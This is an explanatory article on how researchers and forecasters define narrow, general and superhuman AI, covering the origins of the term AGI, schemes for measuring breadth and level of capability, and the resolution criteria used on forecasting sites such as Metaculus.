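# Narrow superhuman performance and general capability: how AI forecasters and industry leaders use the terms

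## What do "narrow", "general" and "superhuman" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as humans. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small set of related tasks, such as playing chess or predicting protein structures. Superhuman performance means doing better than every human on a stated task, although some people use the term to mean only better than most people or most experts. Companies, forecasters and governments use these terms to describe current AI and the AI they expect, and they often disagree about which term fits a publicly available system.

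Two people can agree on every task a system can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model called Astra and said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. The science journalist George Musser gathered the views of researchers who have used the term for years in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and would learn better than people do from far less text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, the programs behind chatbots. More test results would not settle their disagreement, because Bach's condition concerns how a system learns. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in a 2026 essay, imagines three people who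 believe they mean the same thing by AGI. One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools. Another means an AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included.

### Breadth and level

Separating breadth from level clears up some of this confusion. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks at which a system reaches a stated level. Level is how well a system does a task compared with a stated group of humans. Musser describes level as "a second dimension, independent of generality", and the two do vary separately in practice. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind, arranges them in a grid, where "superhuman" means outperforming 100 percent of humans, according to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

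A pocket calculator is extremely narrow and, at its one task, superhuman. It multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, and it can do nothing else. A strong chess engine is also narrow and superhuman, though engineers took decades longer to build one. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Benjamin Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that a bad chess program is exactly as narrow as Deep Blue. So you can't tell how good a system is from the fact that it is narrow.

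Todd tentatively gives GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of a general but weak system. Toner's example is the original ChatGPT of November 2022, which was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a way no earlier AI had been. It would attempt a letter, a recipe, a proof or a computer program, though it did many of them badly.

Frontier models, the most capable AI models of 2026, are harder to classify because their ability depends so heavily on the task. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists some of their achievements. They proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. They also moved a 500,000-line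 piece of software from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Todd, writing early in the year about models that companies have since replaced, found them worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days and at knowing how confident to be in their own statements. Some of those findings are probably out of date, but the general pattern has lasted. Even given the achievements it lists, *From AGI to ASI* still describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to be AGI.

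Researchers call such a pattern uneven or *jagged*: one system is far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. The image comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants, which *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) takes as a starting point. AI help substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. In the same way, a model can answer one question correctly and a similar one wrongly, with equal confidence. AI forecasters usually worry more about unevenness between whole fields of work. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a system that beats humans in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent. Hardly anyone would care if the system couldn't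 read bad handwriting, for example, but if it couldn't learn on the job, nearly every occupation would still need people.

### Which humans, and how general is general?

Both dimensions depend on comparisons that speakers tend to leave unstated, and "human-level" is the worse case. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects it as a basis for any theoretical definition because there is no standard human, no agreed list of tasks, and no fixed time limit or set of tools. Humans also fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic, so no machine will ever match the human profile exactly. This is a good argument against treating "human-level" as a property like mass or temperature. It is a weaker argument against claims that specify the comparison and can be checked, such as "better than the median accountant at preparing this kind of tax return, given the same software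 and a day".

Whether an AI system counts as general or superhuman depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Todd thinks comparisons with randomly chosen people are uninteresting, since employers hire specialists for most jobs. A model that writes legal prose better than most adults but worse than most lawyers would meet the median-human standard on that task but not the specialist one.

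Critics also object to the term "general". The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*) that general intelligence, "artificial or natural", does not exist, because different problems need different abilities, and some of those abilities conflict. Young children, for instance, learn quickly but plan poorly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition based on human abilities cannot be called general, and that AI can be groundbreaking without being general.

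Early advocates of AGI had already conceded much of this. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that human intelligence is "not all that general". They argued that much of it serves vision, movement and social life, and that people need slow aids such as mathematics for other tasks. One system can still cover more tasks than another even if none covers them all, but there is no natural point at which AI becomes general. Todd accepts that any such line is arbitrary but defends drawing it at the human level on practical grounds. In Todd's view, an AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while one that can do almost everything people do is more like an addition to the workforce.

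### Where the terms came from

Superintelligence is the oldest of these ideas. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). The definition requires both breadth ("all the intellectual activities") and superhuman performance ("far surpass"), so a machine that only plays chess could not meet it.

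The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems, conscious or not, that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could stand in for people in essentially any industrial or military operation, such as managing a mine or planning a battle.

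Few people noticed Gubrud's use of the term, and it was coined again around 2002. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which seemed likely to cause trouble. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but Goertzel thought its opposite, "weak AI", was unfair to existing programs, since Deep Blue "is a rather strong chess player". Deep Blue lacked breadth, which is what "general" refers to.

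The book's opening chapter contrasts AGI with "narrow AI", giving chess, medical diagnosis, driving and theorem-proving as examples of the latter. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term AGI spread among researchers who felt that projects such as Deep Blue had drawn the field away from its original goal of building broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. She adds that several of the dismissed narrow projects later helped AI advance.

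For about twenty years, the contrast between narrow and general was adequate. Toner's examples of narrow systems are programs that read zip codes, detect credit card fraud or filter spam, and "general" described clearly enough everything they lacked. No existing system came close to AGI under any definition, so nobody had to decide whether AGI should match humans or exceed them, or whether it had to do most tasks or all of them. It also seemed possible that AI would improve smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, in which case it would meet every definition at about the same time.

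Language models contradict both assumptions. They could attempt a wide range of tasks long before they did them well, and they then became very good at some of those tasks but not others. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that some programs were good at chess, or at checking proofs in particular kinds of logic, but that none were good at mathematical reasoning in general. That is no longer true, and the systems that are now good at mathematical reasoning can also do unrelated tasks such as drafting emails.

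### Three things people call "narrow superhuman"

IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes a "narrow version of superhuman intelligence" that already exists. Its examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Engineers designed each system for one domain, and it has little or no ability outside that domain.

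People now use similar language for a general model that a company has tuned for one field by training it further on, for example, medical cases or computer code. Genewein and colleagues imagine AI groups doing this on a large scale, replaying many lifetimes of experience to train a specialist and then running large numbers of copies. One has to test such a model to find out how much of its original breadth it keeps.

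A general model may also excel in one field without anyone having set out to make it a specialist. Mathematics is the obvious example in 2026. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company tuned a model for a subject or found that the model was good at it anyway, because companies publish little about what goes into training.

"Narrow" used to describe a whole system, so people could infer a good deal from it about what the system could do. AlphaGo, for example, could play Go but could not draft a contract. The term fits general models less well. A general model that proves a famous theorem can also draft a contract, though perhaps poorly, and the training that improved its proofs may or may not have improved its contracts. "Narrow superhuman performance" accurately describes the model's mathematics. But it is a mistake to call the model itself narrow and dismiss the theorem as a result like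 Deep Blue's chess victory, or to conclude that because the model is general and superhuman at mathematics, it is superhuman in general.

### Two transitions

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo. Their ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. They limit the technology because humans could otherwise pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. They also allow that a system only as good as human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. This is reasonable, since no single person is an expert in everything, but it leaves a wide gap between the lowest and highest uses of the word.

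AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach stated levels of ability. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's timeline separates three levels. He gives a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Full AGI", which also covers tasks such as devising new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later, with superintelligence coming after that. Someone who heard only "AGI" could think Legg's forecast was for 2028 or for the 2030s.

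Someone who says that AI has crossed a historic line may therefore mean either of two transitions. The first is from narrow to general AI, and the evidence for it is that one system can handle many tasks it wasn't built for. The second is from human-level to superhuman general AI, which requires evidence of superhuman performance across the whole range of tasks, including those where the system is weakest. A spectacular result in one field doesn't establish either transition by itself.

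The transitions also overlap in time. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current models already are. Gubrud expected something similar in 1997, because a machine that equaled a person would not tire and could be copied without twenty years of education. This overlap may be part of why people conflate the terms. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI. When one of them says AGI does not exist and Agüera y Arcas replies that it has existed for years, they are talking about different transitions, and both could be right.

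## How can breadth and level of ability be measured?

To measure the breadth and level of a system's ability, researchers have to choose a set of tasks, a group of people to compare it with, and a way to combine the results. They choose differently, so a system can count as AGI on one measure and fall well short on another even if both measurements are correct.

### A grid of levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems into a grid by six levels of ability and two categories of breadth. Narrow systems do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues presented the grid at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and have since renamed its fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".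 The example systems in the grid date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online marketplaces for human labor |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
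| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

From level 2 upward, the comparison is only with adults who have the relevant skill. A system at the 50th percentile for writing English writes it as well as the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. For specialist work, this bar is much higher than one set by the median person, who cannot do the work at all.

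A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may reach a higher level on some. In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. Frontier models have since proved new theorems, and the empty cells in the 2023 table are not evidence about the systems of 2026.

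The narrow column places Deep Blue and AlphaGo a level below the chess engine Stockfish, although both beat world champions, probably because their human opponents still won some games. Genewein and colleagues, however, call AlphaGo superhuman in its domain, even though Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers. So even for a system with one task and a public record of results, the level depends on whether "superhuman" means winning the match or never losing a game.

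The general column has bigger problems, because Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks count, what share of them a system must do, or whether some, such as learning new skills, are compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100 percent, since people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do but a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not AGI at a given level. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because a share below 100 percent allows for a few such failures.

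Morris and colleagues do not provide a test, but they say a good one would use realistic tasks that people value, with testers adding new ones over time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, gives the grid only partial credit on this point because the test exists in principle but nobody has specified how to run it. There is also no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

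A system's level can also differ between the laboratory and ordinary use. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, since its pictures are better than most people can draw. But they think it may be only Competent in practice, because most users did not know how to write prompts that produced its best images.

### Degrees of breadth

Two columns are not many for something that comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that one needs to know how general a system is to forecast its effects. They propose five levels of generality, above a zero for systems that can't do any task:

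- **G.1:** The system masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its ability even to closely related tasks.
- **G.2:** It masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- **G.3:** It works successfully in several domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work.
- **G.4:** It works successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains.
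- **G.5:** It can do every human cognitive task.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at G.1. Its successor AlphaZero, which plays chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, would fit G.2. Mastering several games with one learning method was real progress, but both systems are "narrow" on the 2023 grid.

The objection applies more to the table than to the idea behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, and tie it to a stated level of performance. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use words such as "mastery" and "successfully" without saying how good a system has to be. GPT-2 would attempt tasks involving language, logic and creative writing, so it could be rated G.3 or near zero, depending on how well it has to do them.

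A system's breadth therefore depends on the level of ability being measured. A system may be very broad at the level of an unskilled person but quite narrow at the level of an expert. A full description would give the share of tasks on which the system reaches the 50th percentile, the 90th, and so on.

### Averaging over every possible task

These schemes still need someone to pick the tasks. In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that includes every task a computer could simulate. In their definition, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula:

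$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- $\mu$ is an environment, meaning a task together with its rules and rewards. A game of chess against a particular opponent is one example.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the value the agent achieves, meaning the total reward it can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
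- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's overall score.

The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Success in the simpler environment therefore adds about a thousand times as much to the score. The weights have to be unequal because the sum covers infinitely many environments. These weights, together with a standard restriction on how the programs are written, keep the total from exceeding 1.

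Nobody can compute this score. Finding $K(\mu)$ requires finding the shortest program that produces the environment. Some candidate programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. If someone finds a 500-bit program, $K(\mu)$ is at most 500, but there is no general way to confirm that no shorter program exists. The sum also has infinitely many terms. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* quotes Legg and Hutter as accepting that "various practical challenges" stood between their measure and a usable test.

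The measure is also not fully neutral, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-symbol command for chess, chess is a very simple environment and counts heavily. Changing the language alters every $K(\mu)$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the measure to support the idea that intelligence is continuous, so that AGI and ASI are regions on a scale and neither needs an exact boundary. They don't try to calculate any scores. AIXI, a theoretical agent, by definition gets the highest possible score. It is uncomputable too, and real systems could only approximate it. Because AIXI is a learning method, Genewein and colleagues compare it with a language model's architecture and training procedure, not with the finished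 chatbot.

Genewein and colleagues equate their median-human threshold for AGI with "Competent AGI" on the 2023 grid. The match is loose, since the grid's 50th percentile refers to skilled adults. Their ASI is also harder to reach than the grid's top level. The grid requires a system to outperform every individual human, while *From AGI to ASI* requires it to outperform large groups of experts, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. A system that could outperform any single chemist, lawyer or engineer but not a good research institute would therefore count as ASI only on the grid.

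AlphaFold is too narrow to meet this definition. It only predicts protein structures, so it would earn rewards in very few of the environments in the Legg–Hutter sum. Better predictions would raise its rewards in those environments but not in the others.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper bases its tasks on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The paper takes ten domains from the theory, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

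| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, still used these two totals as its examples. Companies have released several generations of models since GPT-5, so 57 does not measure the state of AI at the end of 2026.

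GPT-5's full marks in mathematics mean that it could do the arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus expected of a well-educated adult. Proving a famous conjecture would not raise the score, so it cannot measure superhuman performance. That is reasonable for a test of whether AI has reached the human range. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage is more revealing. It means that GPT-5 could not reliably retain new information from recent experience, something any employee does in the first week of a job.

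Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the domains equally in order to favor breadth. One strange result is that speed, which includes how well a system moves a mouse pointer, counts as much as reasoning. Different weights would also change GPT-5's score. It would be about 51 if memory storage were worth 20 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80, and about 63 if memory storage were left out and the rest rescaled.

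A system needs full marks in every domain to score 100, however the domains are weighted. Below 100, the score works like an average, so a high score can hide a serious gap. A system that cannot store new memories could still score 90, but it would be useless for many jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues say the score does not directly predict automation, because it leaves out specialized professional knowledge.

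### Profiles

Publishing a separate result for each ability keeps such gaps visible. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind follow-up to the 2023 grid, lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and a large sample of people, then work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. They would keep the tasks private so that the answers don't leak into training data, and have a third party check the results.

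Under this scheme, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each. Burnell and colleagues illustrate these cases with invented systems. They don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to score real ones, and they find large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

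Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The 2023 grid compared AI systems with skilled adults, so "above the median" is now an easier standard to meet on tasks that require special training.

Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, including its harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same model can get different scores in different harnesses. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of its ability to search. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

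Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a "jaggedness index" to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores differ. They limit each result to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme ability can't dominate the index. The index is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks.

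In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above average. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41 percent, against a human average of 64.2 percent and a standard deviation of 22.8, so it was 1.02 standard deviations below average. Its jaggedness index was 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 standard deviations above average in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, for an index of 0.91. It did better on both tests, and its results were more even because it improved most on the puzzles, where its predecessor was weak.

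Two tests are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method. The mathematics scores compare the models with experts, while the puzzle scores compare them with people in general, so both models would look more uneven if both tests compared them with ordinary adults. The index also measures only unevenness, not ability, so a system that is equally bad at everything gets 0, as does one that is equally brilliant at everything.

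Morris and colleagues now base a system's overall level on the "floor" of its general capabilities, which its particular strengths exceed. In 2023 they used the level it reached on most tasks. The two rules agree for a system with even abilities but can give very different levels for an uneven one.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates profiles of real systems across eight dimensions and finds that the systems differ more in overall level than in the shape of their profiles. Factual knowledge, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities. The weakest included planning actions, working out how to use one thing to achieve another, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. If current systems share the same weaknesses, comparing them only with one another will make their abilities look more even than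 they are.

### One system, several answers

A system's measured breadth and level of ability depend heavily on the method used. Suppose, for example, that a system is at the 100th percentile in mathematics, the 99th in coding and the 95th in medical diagnosis, but at the 20th in running a shop and the 10th in learning a new job.

Suppose another tester splits running a shop into three tasks (buying stock, serving customers and keeping the accounts), and the system is at the 20th percentile in each. A third tester treats running a shop as one task but splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and calculus, and the system is at the 100th percentile in each.

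| | Original five tasks | Shop split into three | Mathematics split into three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64.8 | 52 | 74.9 |
| Median | 95 | 20 | 99 |
| Minimum | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tasks at or above the human median | 3 of 5 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

If AGI means reaching the human median on more than half of tasks, the first and third testers have found AGI and the second has not, even though all three tested the same system. The median result changes even more than the mean, falling from 95 to 20 because one tester described shopkeeping in more detail.

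This can happen without any intention to mislead. Morris and colleagues mention two catalogs that researchers use to build tests of professional skills. One, from the US government, lists 232 work activities, and the other, from the European Commission, lists about 14,000 skills. An AI system may well be able to handle a different share of each.

The minimum is the only figure in the table that stays the same, which is an argument for judging a system by its lowest score, but it stays the same only because the parts of each task had equal scores. If the system were at the 45th percentile for buying stock, the 12th for serving customers and the 3rd for the accounts, the average for the shop would still be 20, but the minimum would drop to 3. Adding tasks can never raise the minimum, and a long enough list would bring it close to zero for any system or person. It is therefore useful only if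 someone keeps unimportant tasks off the list.

Fixed weights, like those of Hendrycks and colleagues, solve part of the problem. If running a shop is worth 10 points, dividing it into three tasks doesn't raise the total to 30. Testers still have to agree on the domains and their weights, which requires judgment but is easier than agreeing on thousands of tasks.

For someone deciding whether to use the system, the right weight for each task is its share of their own work. A hospital that needs 80 percent diagnosis and 20 percent coding would score the system at 95.8, while a retailer that needs 80 percent shopkeeping and 20 percent learning new jobs would score it at 18. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, recommends that AI providers report performance by task category so that organizations can do this calculation themselves. A score weighted this way is more useful to a buyer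 than a general score, but it can't show whether a system is AGI, because no single organization's work covers the whole range of human tasks.

### Is any list of tasks neutral?

*The Relativity of AGI* formalizes the problem by defining generality as expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, within stated limits on computing power, memory, time and tools. The distribution specifies how much each task counts. Without one, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, just as "taller" is undefined until someone says taller than whom. In the invented example, the two testers disagree because they use different distributions. Splitting the shop into three raises its weight from one-fifth to three-sevenths.

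That part of the argument is convincing. The paper also argues that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can make a system no longer count as AGI, but that depends on what "small" means. Suppose each task is scored between 0 and 1, and someone moves 1 percent of the total weight from some tasks to others. The average can't change by more than 0.01, so only a system that had barely passed would now fail. But a change can also be small because each new task closely resembles an old one. The average could then fall a long way, because a model may solve a problem and fail a slightly reworded version. Testers can guard against this by varying the wording and format of their tasks, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

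The paper's claim that no computable procedure can perfectly certify AGI matters less in practice, because similar limits apply to ordinary software and people still learn a good deal from testing it.

A different objection is that humans are a poor model of generality. Judah Goldfeder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and two colleagues make this case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess compared with the best computers, and that people call him good only because humans in general are bad at it. In their view, evolution made people skilled at what they needed to survive, such as walking and seeing, and these skills feel easy although they are hard for machines. People don't notice the many tasks they can't do, so they mistake their own range for generality.

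Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their argument is stronger, because with unlimited time and memory, a laptop running an exhaustive search program would also be general, and the word would no longer separate people from very simple machines.

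A measure of AGI can refer to the tasks people care about, so it doesn't need humans to be general in any absolute sense. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the set to tasks of "current and future human interest". Economists measure inflation in a similar way, by tracking the price of a basket of goods that households buy. The basket is specific to humans, but it is still a good way to measure changes in living costs. Likewise, we can test whether an AI system can do people's accounts even though people lack some abilities, such as echolocation.

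Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the same idea. Their alternative to AGI is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do. Someone has to decide what is important and list it.

Human interests are a sufficient reference for measuring AI, although they don't produce a single correct list of tasks, because people care about different things and can divide the same work into three tasks or thirty. It is therefore sensible to try several reasonable lists and see which conclusions hold for all of them. On every list, the invented system is better than everyone at mathematics and worse than about nine in ten people at learning a new job. Whether it can do most tasks as well as the median human depends on the list.

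Learning may deserve more weight than other abilities for this reason. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how quickly a system picks up new tasks instead of how well it does familiar ones. Among their opponents, Morris and colleagues call learning essential to generality, and Burnell and colleagues make it one of their ten faculties. If the invented system rose from the 10th percentile to the 90th at learning new jobs, it could probably learn to run a shop, so it would matter less whether the list included running one. Testers would still have to decide which new jobs to try it on.

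## What do forecasters mean when they put a date on AGI?

Forecasters need a threshold written down in advance, clearly enough that people who disagree about AI can later agree on whether a system has reached it. Otherwise, a forecaster could see how a system performs and then choose the measure that suits it.

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes nine predictions for the following twelve months, the last of which is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, explains that Benaich grades the previous year's predictions in each report (most recently two right, five partly right and three wrong) and checks every condition when a prediction has several. But "AGI 2027" comes without a definition, so Lee doubts that anyone will be able to grade it. The prediction was already true by Agüera y Arcas's standard when Benaich wrote it, while by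 Bach's standard it could fail however well the models of 2027 perform.

Forecasting sites make AGI forecasts checkable by publishing resolution criteria, the written conditions under which a question counts as settled. However, conditions that are easy to check often don't quite match what people wanted to know.

### Metaculus: four tests in one system

Metaculus is a forecasting site that combines its users' predictions into a community estimate. It has two well-known questions about AGI. The easier threshold is in Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which requires a single system that can do all of the following:

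- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by convincing judges in a typed conversation that it is human
- score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which one has to use common sense to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages
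- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

A typical college-educated person should find all four easy. The other question, about the "first general AI", has harder tests, which only some people need to be able to pass:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes text, images and audio, with judges who ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine
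- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people
- average at least 90 percent on a large set of exam questions from many academic subjects, with at least 75 percent in every subject
- solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each

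Both questions also require the system to be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress while it builds the model car. The criteria, as Andy Matuschak quotes them in his online notes, rule out a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that each specialize in one test.

Both questions were still open in mid-2026. The Metaculus community's median forecast for weakly general AI was September 3, 2027, and the middle half of its forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For the first general AI, the median was November 8, 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

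A system could pass either set of tests without much general ability. None of the tests involves doing a job for a month, or noticing that a plan has gone wrong and changing it. The tests have also been public for years, so a company could train one model on all four. That model would satisfy the "unified" rule, which excludes four separate programs combined into one system.

People disagree about whether the harder criteria are too easy or too hard. On the prediction market Manifold, a question called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76 percent, but that figure comes from a handful of traders, so it is weak evidence of what forecasters think. The question's creator worries, reasonably, that a rigid model that can't develop truly new capabilities for itself might still qualify. Matuschak thinks the harder criteria describe something closer to a weak superintelligence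 than to AGI. Both views make sense if the first is based on what the tests leave out and the second on how few people could pass all of them.

A bundle of tests can also fail in the opposite way, when one outdated test delays the answer after AI has passed the others. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) summarized a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. In Mollick's view, AI had already met three of the four conditions for weakly general AI. GPT-3 had passed the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, which left only the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question requires one system to meet all the conditions, and those are three different models, but a newer model that passed all three tests would still need to pass the Atari one. Companies have little reason to attempt it, because no customer needs an AI that can explore every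 room of an old video game.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, with judges trying to catch the machine out. The Loebner contest no longer takes place, so Metaculus administrators have to decide whether another test is close enough. They have looked for guidance in transcripts of past contests, where the judges asked chatbots Winograd questions. A forecaster who expects strict administrators should therefore give a later date than one who expects lenient ones, even if the two forecasters agree completely about AI.

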